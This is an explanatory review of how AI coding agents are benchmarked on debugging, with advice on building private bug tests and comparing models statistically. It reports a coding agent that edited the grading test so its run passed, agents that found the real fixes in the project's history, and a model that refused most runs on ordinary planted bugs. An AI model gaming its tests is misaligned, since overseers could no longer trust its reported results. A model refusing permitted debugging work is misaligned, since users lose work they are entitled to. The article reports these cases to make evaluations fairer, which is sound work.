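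Both are clearly ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the cheaper models in the study. Gemini named only 1.4 blocks per diagnosis, compared with 3.3 for Astra, which helps explain why Gemini has the highest precision and the lowest coverage of the four. Kimi K2.6 is about 10 points behind the leaders. Its interval overlaps slightly with theirs, but a gap that large is probably real. Kimi used about 20 times as many tokens as Astra.

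The harness also affected block coverage. GPT-5.2-Codex reached 59.5% in the plain harness but only 49.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, where it named fewer blocks.

The last column counts the bugs for which a model's block coverage varied by more than 20 points across its three runs. If someone could always pick the best of the three diagnoses, coverage would rise to 76.5% for Astra and 78.4% for Opus 5.5. Running these models again therefore recovers some of the missing code, but they miss most of it in every run.

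### How much the bug report matters

The wording of the bug report made a large difference. In 75 of the 120 cases, the agent had no usable stack trace (a list of the function calls in progress when a program crashed). In 16 of these, the report mentioned a faulty function by name, and Astra reached 94.8% block coverage. In another 42, the report didn't mention any faulty function, class or file, and Astra's coverage was 65.6%.

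GPT-5.2-Codex, an older model, scored 82.8% and 44.9% on the same two groups. The newer model did much better on vague reports, but still scored 29 points lower on them than on the other group. Vague reports also made diagnoses less stable. GPT-5.5's diagnoses varied widely on 12 of the 42 bugs with vague reports, but on only 2 of the 16 where the report included the function's name.

A stack trace can point to the wrong place. In seven of the study's bugs, the program crashed in one component because of a fault in another, and the bug report named none of the faulty code. Of the 17 combinations of model and harness in the study, 12 scored below 40% on these bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 14.3%, compared with 44.9% on vague reports with no trace. A misleading trace may be worse than none, but seven bugs are too few to be sure.

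These comparisons are observational, so the 29-point gap doesn't show how much a model would gain if a developer added the function's name to a vague report. Someone who can name the faulty function has often done part of the diagnosis already, and the bug may have been easier to begin with. But the gap is a good reason not to judge a model on well-documented bugs if people like the librarian will report most of the real ones.

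### Stopping at the first plausible explanation

A detailed report can mislead an agent too. One of the 120 failures, ZooKeeper-2845, comes from a system that keeps a small shared database identical on several servers. One server acts as leader, and the servers need a majority, called a quorum, to agree on changes. Each server also records changes in a log on its own disk. The report describes this sequence:

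1. Server C, the leader, writes a change to its log.
2. Servers A and B restart before they receive the change.
3. A and B form a new quorum without it.
4. C restarts and replays the change from its log.
5. C now has data that A and B lack.

The bug report repeatedly mentions leader election and quorums, and ZooKeeper has a folder called `quorum` with the code for both. An agent that starts there finds plenty of relevant code and can form a coherent explanation based on faulty synchronization. But the root cause is in the function that shuts a server down, which is in a file outside that folder. To shorten the interruption during elections, the developers had changed ZooKeeper to keep its database in memory through a restart, and this let outdated data survive into the next quorum.

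A small difference in what a model searches for can determine whether it finds a bug. In two runs, GPT-5.3-Codex began by searching for the code that kept the database in memory. In one, it moved on to the code that loads and synchronizes the database, and wrongly blamed synchronization. In the other, it also searched for "clear" and "shutdown", opened the shutdown function and found the cause.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues call this problem tunnel vision, in which agents keep pursuing their first plausible explanation when they should look elsewhere. To measure it, they checked whether the agent's final diagnosis in each of 124 runs involved either of the first two source files it had opened. It did in 98 runs, of which 71 (72%) succeeded. Of the other 26 runs, only 9 (35%) succeeded.

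That is weak evidence of stubbornness, because an agent with a good report opens the right file immediately and has no reason to move on. Hard bugs take more searching and end in failure more often. Most of these runs also used the OpenCode harness, which the researchers didn't try with Astra or Opus 5.5.

A better test is to prevent agents from committing early and see whether they solve more tasks. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with ECLoop, a program that sits between the agent and the code. A language model reads the bug report and lists what the agent should examine before each kind of change. For example, the agent may have to read the code that calls a function before editing it. ECLoop then checks the commands the agent has run, and holds back an edit or a final patch if the agent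 has skipped something on the list.

Across all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, ECLoop raised GPT-5-mini's solve rate by 10.4 percentage points in one harness and 11.8 in another. It raised the solve rate of MiniMax-M2.5, the stronger model, by 5.0 and 4.8 points. The agents also used slightly fewer tokens, presumably because they wasted less work on bad ideas.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation between early patching and failure in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, because Xu and colleagues changed what the agents did and compared the results. Some of the gain may come from the list ECLoop gives the agent of what it has yet to examine, rather than from the delay. A model that already investigates thoroughly would probably gain less.

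Agents make similar mistakes in other command-line work. Among 1,184 failed runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026), the most common decisive error was acting on an unchecked assumption about the task or the environment, which accounted for 30.7% of the failures.

### Possible flaws in the DistDebug-Bench scores

The researchers ran the models at medium effort wherever they could choose the effort level, so the scores may understate what the models can do at higher settings. They also left out most bugs whose fixes changed more than 100 lines, because the faulty code would have been hard to mark. Real incidents may therefore be harder than the benchmark suggests.

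All 120 bugs are public, and in early trials agents found the actual fixes among later changes in the project's history, as they had on SWE-bench Pro. The researchers then deleted the later history and removed the bug's number from the folder names. They also searched the record of each run for that number, and discarded and repeated any run that contained it. This check flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 runs before the cleanup and 4 afterward.

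Contamination is harder to rule out, but memory probably doesn't explain much of the scores. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the reports for 66 bugs without access to the code, and it named 21.1% of the faulty functions. When they added the bug's number, which might have helped it recall the bug, it named 17.1%. With access to the code, it named 46.7%. The models also did no better on old bugs than on recent ones, although the old ones had been public for longer.

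The answer key could also be too narrow, because a failure sometimes has more than one reasonable explanation and an agent gets no credit for one that the human annotators didn't mark. The researchers reread 20 of GPT-5.4's diagnoses that had scored zero. Sixteen were wrong or incomplete, but the other four were correct explanations that identified a different plausible piece of code from the one the annotators had marked.

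In a larger check, two AI reviewers looked at 178 faulty blocks that had been scored as missed. They agreed that the agent had in fact found the fault in an estimated 4.5% of cases, which would add 2.3 points to the average score. One reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, credited agents more often, and its judgments alone would add 7.2 points. Even with that increase, the best models would remain far below the near-perfect scores on short programs.

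Even human annotators who had seen the fix agreed on the faulty blocks only about 86% of the time before they settled their differences. A score of 100% may therefore be an unrealistic standard.

Still, missing the marked code seems to matter for repairs. In a small trial with six bugs, a repair agent edited the faulty block in 9 of 18 attempts when given a high-scoring diagnosis, 2 of 18 with no diagnosis, and none of 18 with a low-scoring one.

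### Bugs with no visible failure

The librarian could at least see a wrong date on the screen. Other bugs stay hidden until somebody enters an unusual value, so to find them a developer has to question code that seems to work.

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 173 faulty programs that AI models had written for programming contests. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the contest's official tests. The researchers tested 12 models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex and two smaller GPT-5 models, four models from the Gemini 3 and 3.1 series, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 Nano.

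A model had to write a test that exposed the bug, which meant finding an input the program handled wrongly and stating the correct output. Many valid tests don't do this. For example, a test that lends a book in Berlin would never reveal the institute's bug.

When the models were told the program had a bug, they exposed it 61.3% of the time on average. Opus 4.6 did best at 79.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 26.0%. When the models had to determine whether there was a bug, the average fell to 49.9%. Opus 4.6 dropped only to 75.1%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 68.8% to 48.0%.

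The models' main difficulty was finding an input that triggered the bug. When a model found one, it nearly always gave the correct output too. Every program in the set had a bug, so the results don't measure how often these models would report bugs in correct code. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

Writing a test first didn't help the models repair the programs. On average, they fully repaired 47.6% of them when told only that a bug existed, and 41.6% when they first had to write their own test. A test that missed the bug tended to lead the model to a wrong fix, much as a bad diagnosis did in the distributed systems.

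In the LeetCode experiment, models also saw no failing test but found nearly every bug. Its newer models and easier task probably explain part of the gap, but the faults also differed. Daxerer and colleagues damaged one line of a correct solution, so the fault didn't fit the code around it. In *VIBEPASS*, the program's author had often misunderstood the problem or overlooked something. A missing special case accounted for 32% of the bugs, and those programs may contain no wrong line to notice.

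### Questions about unfamiliar code

An agent also has to understand what a program does before it can explain why the program fails. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammad, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 15 questions based on code-review comments from 13 open-source projects. One question asks whether two ways of looking up a table entry would behave differently at a particular point in the code. A good answer explains that they treat missing entries differently, but that in this program the entry is never missing.

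The researchers tested 20 models, mostly from 2025, and graded the answers by hand. Grok 4 scored 69.29%, Claude Opus 4 scored 68.53% and GPT-5 scored 67.80%. These three scores were too close to rank, and Grok 4 was significantly better than only the seven weakest models. The test also included Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open-weight models.

Most of the points came from partly correct answers. Grok 4 and Opus 4 each answered 2 of the 15 questions perfectly in all three attempts, and no other model did so on more than one. On average, the models made false statements about the code when answering 58.3% of the questions. In debugging, a false statement is worse than an omission, because an agent may base its whole diagnosis on something untrue.

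The models did worst on questions about how a project's own code behaves, averaging 55.0%. They averaged 63.7% on questions about how the project uses outside libraries, perhaps because they had seen more examples of those libraries in other programs. There were only nine questions of these two kinds, so the difference could easily be chance. Mohammad and colleagues did not test models from late 2026, which would probably do better.

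### Signs that a bug will be hard

Many bugs have more than one of the features below. The evidence is strongest for vague reports and hidden faults, and weakest for misleading stack traces and project-specific behavior.

| Feature of the bug | Evidence | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The report doesn't mention any of the faulty code | With no stack trace, GPT-6 Astra covered 65.6% of faulty blocks, against 94.8% when a faulty function's name appeared in the report (Jiang, Liu and colleagues) | The bugs in the two groups may differ in other ways |
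| The crash happens in a different component from the fault, and the report names none of the faulty code | 12 of 17 combinations of model and harness covered less than 40% of faulty blocks (Jiang, Liu and colleagues) | Only seven bugs |
| The symptoms suggest a plausible but wrong explanation | Agents got stuck on quorum code in ZooKeeper-2845 (Jiang, Liu and colleagues); making agents investigate before editing raised scores by 4.8 to 11.8 points (Xu and colleagues) | The experiment used weaker models and mostly easier bugs |
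| Nothing visibly fails | Models exposed 61.3% of bugs when they knew a bug existed and 49.9% when they didn't (Bansal and colleagues) | Contest programs, with one run per model |
| The code has tangled loops or double negatives | GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 lost 2.1 to 3.8 points, and GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing (Daxerer and colleagues) | Short programs with planted faults |
| The fault depends on how the project's own code behaves | Models scored 55.0% on such questions, against 63.7% on questions about libraries (Mohammad and colleagues) | Nine questions, and models mostly from 2025 |

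## Building a test from your own bugs

A team that has kept its bug reports has most of what it needs to test models on its own code. Each fixed bug comes with a description of the problem, the code that caused it and a repair that worked. The team can restore the old code, hide the repair and see whether an agent fixes the bug.

The steps of preparation, in order, are choosing the bugs, restoring the code, removing the answer, deciding what the agent may see and do, writing the grading rule, and checking that the tests grade fairly. It is worth paying for runs only after these steps are done.

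### Choosing the bugs

Small bugs are the easiest to collect, which is partly why they fill the public benchmarks. A team that wants help with hard bugs should include some in its test that took skilled people days to fix. Ticket dates are a poor guide to how long a fix took, because a simple bug can wait in a queue for weeks. The person who fixed the bug is more likely to know.

Starting from every bug fixed in a certain period is safer than starting from the ones people remember. A test made of bugs that defeated the team's current assistant will make that assistant look worse than its rivals, even if it is just as good.

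In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Google researchers Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) started with bugs fixed between 26 June and 30 August 2024 and narrowed them down to 178. People had reported 78 of these, and automatic checking tools had reported the other 100. The researchers dropped bugs whose fixes ran to 150 lines or more, bugs whose reports included screenshots, and bugs whose tests gave inconsistent results. Filters like these make a test practical, but some also remove hard bugs, so a team should record how many bugs each filter removes.

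Testing on private code is worth the effort because that code differs from the code in public benchmarks. Rondon and colleagues compared 2,000 Google bugs with SWE-bench and found that 18% of Google's reports contained two or more terms that looked like names from the code, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench. Nearly all the SWE-bench fixes were under 100 lines, compared with about 40% of Google's. Company code can also be much larger. The two private repositories in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) average more than 100,000 source files, while the open-source ones average 3,000.

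Outsiders can't check a private test. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) points out that outsiders can't rule out a bias toward the vendor's own agent in a closed benchmark. That is a good reason to distrust a vendor's private score, but it matters less to a team testing other companies' models for its own use.

Bugs from public code should be recent, ideally fixed after the model's training data ends. Older bugs can also be used if the code has never left the company, though old software is harder to get running again.

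### Restoring the code and removing the answer

One way to restore the code is to go back to the version just before the fix. The outside libraries have to go back to earlier versions too, because a newer library may hide the bug or stop the program from starting. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark built from 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed, uses Docker images (packaged copies of a working environment) that contain only library versions available on the chosen date.

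*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, used at Meta. The company keeps its code in one enormous repository, and its search tools cover only the latest version, so an agent working on old code would get search results that didn't match. Some of the older tools also expire after a month. The researchers therefore keep today's code and undo only the fix. This stops working when later changes conflict with undoing the fix, so they regularly replace old tasks with new ones.

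Undoing a single change can leave clues elsewhere in the code. Suppose that, after fixing the due-date bug, the language institute's developers wrote "Due dates are plain dates, never times" in a comment in another file. Undoing the fix wouldn't remove that comment, which would give the agent part of the answer.

An agent working on an old version of the code can look up the fix if the project's Git history still contains it, as it did in SWE-bench Pro. The simplest remedy is to give the agent a fresh copy whose history stops at the bug. The team should also remove release notes, links to the fix and later comments on the ticket, and block internet access if the code is public.

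Internal tools can also leak the answer. At Meta, a developer's request might mention a change by number, as in "address the CI failure on diff D123", and the agent could look up that change and find the solution. Jha and colleagues discard such requests. Searching the trajectories for the fix's number after the first runs is also worthwhile, since this check exposed many leaks in DistDebug-Bench.

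### What the agent may see and do

A fair rule is to give the agent what a developer had when work on the bug began. That normally means the original report with its logs, screenshots and any bad advice, because tidying it up would make the test easier than the real work.

Some bug reports don't contain enough information for anyone to fix the bug. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers read every task description to confirm that it required no private knowledge. They could be fairly confident because the projects were open source and all their communication was public. At a company, the crucial detail may have come up in a phone call. Linear, which makes project-tracking software, had its agent attempt every incoming bug and found that this didn't work well because the reports lacked the context needed to fix a bug in one attempt.

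A missing detail can make a simple bug look hard. Ky, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, accepts its retry setting as either a number or an object with several fields. Its `extend()` function creates a new client that inherits settings from an existing one. Suppose a user reports that retries "stop working after extend" but doesn't mention that the setting was a number. An agent might test with an object, see that retries work, and start looking for the bug somewhere else.

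In a small independent test, three tiers of Claude made 28 runs on recent bugs in ky, immer (which helps programs update data safely) and decimal.js (which does precise decimal arithmetic). Missing information reportedly mattered more than how hard the bugs looked. This is weak evidence because it comes from a machine-written summary of the test, but it fits the large effect of report quality in DistDebug-Bench.

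Twenty-eight runs are too few to rank the three models, even if every run is recorded perfectly. If the runs are split evenly, each model gets about nine, and a model that succeeds in seven of nine could have a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 94%. Results from three JavaScript libraries are also weak evidence of how the models would perform on a large private system. Comparing different bugs can't show whether a model failed because information was missing or because the bug was hard, since the bugs with poor reports may also be harder.

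A team can separate the two by making two versions of a task, one with the original report and one with the missing fact added. If the agent fails the first and solves the second, better reports may help more than a better model. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet at the password-manager company 1Password, tested how ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repaired six serious security flaws. The prompts varied in how correct their information was, as well as how complete.

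The team must also decide whether the agent may run the program. If developers will let it run code in daily work, the test should too, since running code helped weaker models find faults even in tiny programs. If the program depends on outside services, the test needs safe substitutes for them. In one task in Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), the agent must repair a billing system that issues invoices without tax, and is given a practice version of the tax service.

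A team comparing models should run them all in the same harness, while a team choosing a product should test each model in the tool its developers would use. Fullscript, whose software interprets patients' lab results for health practitioners, did the latter to find out which combination of model and tool was most useful per dollar on one repository, under its own safety rules.

### Writing the grading rule

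The team should write the scoring rule before any run, because it's easy to make an exception for a clever patch after reading it. The rule should also cover runs that end without a patch. When the software vendor Latitude tested models on planted bugs, Claude Fable 5 refused in 16 of its 18 runs on the harder set. The team should probably count a refusal as a failure, since the bug remains, but record it separately because rewording the request might help.

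A test should grade diagnosis and repair separately. In a developer's experiments on Kubernetes bugs, published by CNCF (2026), agents often found the right files but misjudged how far the problem extended. Finding the right files is useful to a team that plans to write its own fixes, but a single grade for the repair wouldn't show that the agents had done it.

Grading a diagnosis requires an answer key, and the engineer who fixed the bug may not be a reliable source for one. When the delivery company DoorDash built a test for code-review agents, it asked engineers to judge possible problems in their own past changes. Their judgments were valuable but frequently wrong. DoorDash compared these judgments with the original findings and an AI judge's verdicts, then reexamined the evidence by hand wherever the three disagreed.

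Tests can grade a repair if they check what the program does and don't require one particular way of writing it. Rondon and colleagues excluded bugs whose tests depended on a "magic constant", such as a new function name or message that an agent couldn't work out from the report or the code. Specific Labs similarly requires that the task state any behavior the tests check, or that the agent reasonably be able to discover it.

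Passing tests doesn't prove that a repair is good. Rondon and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, 20 times on each of 178 bugs. It produced at least one passing patch for 93 of them, but the researchers found a patch equivalent to the human fix for only 57. Some of the other passing patches may also have been acceptable, but for a hard bug, someone should read the patches that pass.

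Mierczuk and colleagues counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing anything else the program did. Both models seldom met this standard. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. The flaws were unusually complex, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary bugs, but the same standard works for those too.

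### Keeping the tests out of reach

The agent should not be able to read or change the grading tests. In Latitude's evaluation, five models could see the tests and solved every run they attempted, so the results showed differences in cost but not which model was better at debugging.

An agent can also alter the tests. *Your coding agent can cheat on its tests*, a blog post by agnitripathi, describes a run on a bug in conan, a package manager for C and C++. The agent wrote a correct fix, but it also edited the test that graded it to match its code. The benchmark marked the run as solved.

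Keeping the grading tests on another machine prevents both problems. When the agent finishes, the tester applies its patch to a clean copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests and runs them. The agent can still use the project's ordinary tests while it works. If it edits one, the tester restores the original before grading.

### Checking the test before using it

Before any model runs, the team should try the hidden tests on the old code and on at least three patches:

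- The old code must fail, or the tests don't detect the bug.
- The reference patch must pass, or the environment or the tests are broken.
- A deliberately incomplete fix must fail, or the tests will reward half a repair.
- A correct fix written differently must pass, or the tests are checking for the original developer's code.

The incomplete fix should be nearly correct, such as a patch that repairs only one of two faulty files. ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program that they can run but not read, keeps a test only if the real program passes it and a dummy fails, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*. Almost any test will catch a dummy, but a partial fix is much harder to catch. It helps to ask a developer who hasn't seen the original fix to write the alternative one.

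Tests can also fail at random. Jha and colleagues run each test three times on the code without the fix and count only the third result, because the first runs in Meta's system often fail while the environment starts up. A smaller team can run every test a few times and discard those whose results change.

Strengthening the tests has better evidence behind it than most of the procedure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which grades the research behind various practices, cites several strong studies on strengthening tests but rates the evidence for testing on one's own workload as only "directional".

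### The due-date bug as a task

The institute's task starts with the librarian's report, word for word, including her suggestion to add a day. The agent gets the code from before the fix, a sample database with loans from Berlin and Denver, and permission to run the program with the clock set to either city's time. It doesn't get the later ticket comment in which a developer blamed the conversion to universal time.

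There are five hidden tests. The first three fail on the old code:

1. A new loan in Denver, due on 10 June, shows 10 June.
2. A Denver loan renewed until 24 June shows 24 June.
3. A Denver loan already in the database shows the correct date.
4. A loan in Berlin still shows the correct date.
5. The nightly reminder email still goes out on the right day.

All five check only what a librarian or borrower would see, so the agent can store the date however it likes. The reference patch stores plain dates and converts the existing loans. A different correct fix leaves the stored times alone and has the whole program read the dates in universal time. The institute's developers write both, along with two bad patches, and check that the results match this table:

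| Code | New loan, Denver | Renewal, Denver | Existing loan, Denver | Loan, Berlin | Reminder email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Reference patch | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Different correct fix | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reference patch without the renewal code | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| One day added on the loans page | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

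Without the renewal test, the patch that leaves out the renewal code would pass, so an agent could miss half the bug and get full marks.

A patch that fails an essential check gets zero, as in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The institute applies this rule only to the repair, so a good diagnosis still counts when the patch fails.

| Item | Points | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0 or 7 | All five hidden tests pass |
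| Code quality | 0 to 3 | A developer who doesn't know which model wrote the patch grades it; zero if the repair failed |
| Diagnosis, scored separately | 0 to 2 | One point for identifying the conversion to universal time, and one for finding it in both the saving and the renewal code |
| No patch | 0 for repair | Record whether the agent refused, ran out of time or reached the spending limit |

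The weights are a matter of judgment. An institute that wants agents to work unsupervised might ignore code quality and care only about the seven points.

### How much a small test can show

Private tests have shown differences between models, but a small test can't show which of two closely matched models is better. Jha and colleagues tested five models on Meta's tasks, which came from 132 real requests to a coding assistant. Solve rates ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Bug fixes were a minority of the tasks, so a team choosing a model for debugging should look at those results separately, even though that leaves fewer tasks.

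Specific Labs licensed private code from companies and tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks, running each combination eight times per task. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 31 successes in 80 runs (38.8%), and GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI came second with 27 (33.8%). A single task that Fable always solved and Astra never did would shift the gap by ten points, twice its actual size. In Pigott's test of 100 tasks in a single harness, Astra finished 17 points ahead of Fable.

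A single developer can learn something from even fewer tasks. For *I Tested Claude Fable 5 Against Private Benchmarks It Has Never Seen*, Ali Khallad rebuilt four bugs from past projects as small broken applications and graded the patches with hidden tests. Fable 5 missed a bug that the older Sonnet 4.6 caught. Each model had only one attempt per task, so this doesn't show that Sonnet is better at such bugs, or even that Fable 5 would miss this one again. But it gives Khallad a specific failure to investigate, in code whose correct behavior he already knows.

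## Comparing models over repeated runs

A coding agent can fix a bug in one run and fail on the same bug in the next, even if nothing has changed. A fair comparison therefore needs several runs of each model on each bug, and an estimate of how much of the difference between models is due to chance.

### Solving a bug once and solving it every time

Pass@1 is the average share of bugs a model solves in a single run. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k.

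Suppose two models, Steady and Erratic, both have a pass@1 of 70% on a set of 100 bugs. Steady fixes the same 70 bugs on every run and never fixes the other 30. Erratic has a 70% chance of fixing any bug on any run, so it fixes a given bug three times in a row with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, and fails three times in a row with probability 0.3³, or about 3%.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
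|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Erratic | 70% | 97% | 34% |

A developer who can recognize a correct fix would prefer Erratic, because three runs nearly always produce one. If nobody can tell the good patch from the bad ones, the extra runs only add patches to read, and pass@3 overstates how often the developer will end up with a correct fix. Steady is the better choice for work that nobody will check, provided the team can learn which kinds of bug it fixes.

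Real models fall somewhere between these two, so pass^k has to come from actual runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the standard formulas. If an agent makes m runs on a bug and c of them succeed, then

pass@k = the average over all bugs of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = the average over all bugs of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, if an agent fixes a bug in three of five runs, there are ten ways to pick two of the runs. Both runs succeeded in three of these pairs and both failed in one, so the bug contributes 0.3 to pass^2 and 0.9 to pass@2.

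Raising pass@1 to the power k can give a badly wrong estimate of pass^k. Devstral 2, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, had a pass@1 of 63.5% in one of the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, like Erratic, its pass^5 would have been about 10%. Its actual pass^5 was 49.1%, because it solved many tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

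The three-run experiment by Jiang and colleagues on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks gives these figures:

| Model | Failed runs (of 300) | Tasks with mixed results | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 16 | 76.7% | 82–87% | 66–71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82 | 7 | 72.7% | 76% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 91 | 14 | 69.7% | 75–79% | 61–65% |

These figures are ranges because a task with mixed results may have had one success or two. Claude's 230 successes could mean that it solved anywhere from 66 to 71 tasks every time. Claude has the best average, but Gemini may have solved as many tasks reliably, or a few more. Jiang and colleagues graded every patch three times and got the same verdict each time, so the mixed results came from the agents, not from unstable tests.

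A similar split appears among the newer models that Vrdoljak, Pigott and colleagues tested for *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, whose tasks include new features as well as bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. In five runs of each task, Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 of the 100 tasks and Astra on 36. However, Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5.

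Opus 5.5 was slightly more likely than Astra to get full marks on a single attempt, so the figures don't quite support Vrdoljak and colleagues' suggestion that users who need a single attempt to be right should choose Astra. Astra's consistency is more useful to a team that repeatedly sends an agent the same kinds of job and wants to learn which ones it can leave unsupervised.

### The other dimensions of reliability

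Repeating a run under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions and score each from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the researchers did | How they computed the score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | The average of three parts: how similar the outcomes, the actions and the costs were across runs |
| Robustness | Made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded the instructions | Accuracy after each change divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1, then averaged |
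| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules, such as an incorrect refund | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of the violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% could still get a high average score.

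They score the similarity of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Applied to the runs of Jiang and colleagues, the formula gives 0.94 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.88 for GPT-5 and 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved the most tasks.

That result also shows that progress on hard tasks can lower the consistency score for a while. A model that used to fail on a bug every time and now fixes it half the time has improved, but its consistency on that bug has fallen from 1 to 0. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because going from no successes to some can never reduce it. Pass^k is therefore more useful than consistency to someone who wants bugs fixed.

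Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score, so this can't fully explain why reliability rose less than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on the customer-service benchmark, τ-bench, and barely on the web-research benchmark, GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and stated more accurate confidence levels, but they were hardly more consistent.

The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, because an earlier audit found errors in 24 of the original 50. With the faulty tasks included, the agents looked much less predictable, since a confident agent with a correct answer was sometimes marked wrong. Hidden tests that reject correct patches would make debugging agents look less predictable in the same way.

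The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each benchmark used a single harness. The *ExpertCrowd-SWE* runs cover later models and are closer to debugging, but they measure only consistency and don't test how the models perform when requests are reworded or tools fail.

### Why identical runs turn out differently

A language model writes text one token at a time, and usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, so in theory every run is the same.

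Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between repeated runs of three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral 2. They ran each model in two harnesses and at two temperatures, with ten runs per combination on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. With everything held constant, the best and worst of a combination's ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart.

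Temperature 0 did not remove the variation. Small rounding differences in the computers that run the model can still change which token has the highest probability. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%.

A single different word can change whether a run succeeds. In a task about Django's code for splitting lists into pages, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run went straight to one file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

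These accidents largely cancel out over a whole benchmark. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of GPT-4 on a smaller version of SWE-bench all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%. Yet the model solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run, so it solved a somewhat different set each time. Similarly, in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more than any other model's, but its overall score was the most stable. A model with a stable overall score may therefore still fix a particular bug in one run and fail to fix it in the next.

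Scores vary more between runs on a small test because random differences on individual tasks have less chance to cancel out. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, a model's score on 500 tasks typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. On 60 similar bugs, that would be about 4 points, so the same model could easily score 6 points higher or lower on the next run.

### Comparing two models bug by bug

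Suppose the language institute tests models A and B once each on 60 old bugs. A solves 40 and B solves 34, a lead of 10 percentage points. The totals leave out something important, which is how often the two models disagreed:

| | B solves the bug | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves the bug** | 30 | 10 |
| **A fails** | 4 | 16 |

The models had the same result on 46 bugs, and those bugs don't help to decide which model is better. Of the other 14, A did better on 10 and B on 4. If the models were equally good, each of these 14 bugs would be like a coin toss, and 14 tosses give ten or more heads about 9% of the time. Ten or more tails are equally likely, so the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is about 18%, usually written as p = 0.18. Statisticians call this an exact McNemar test.

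By the usual standard of p < 0.05, the institute hasn't shown that A is better, though it hasn't shown that the models are equal either. A is still the better bet if the two cost the same, but the evidence wouldn't justify paying much more for it.

The same totals could have been stronger evidence. If A had solved all 34 bugs that B solved and 6 more, the two models would have differed on only six bugs, all in A's favor, and p would be 0.03. The team needs the result for every bug to make this calculation, so a leaderboard that publishes only totals isn't enough.

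*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied the test to the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, whose entries date from 2023 to 2025. It compared adjacent agents in the top thirty. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly, even though the benchmark has 500 tasks. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish between them.

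Most of the bugs in a team's own test can also fail to distinguish between models. If every model fixes the same 35 of the institute's 60 bugs and none fixes another 10, only the remaining 15 are useful for comparing them. Easy bugs are still worth keeping to check that a new model hasn't become worse at them, but adding more won't help to choose between good models.

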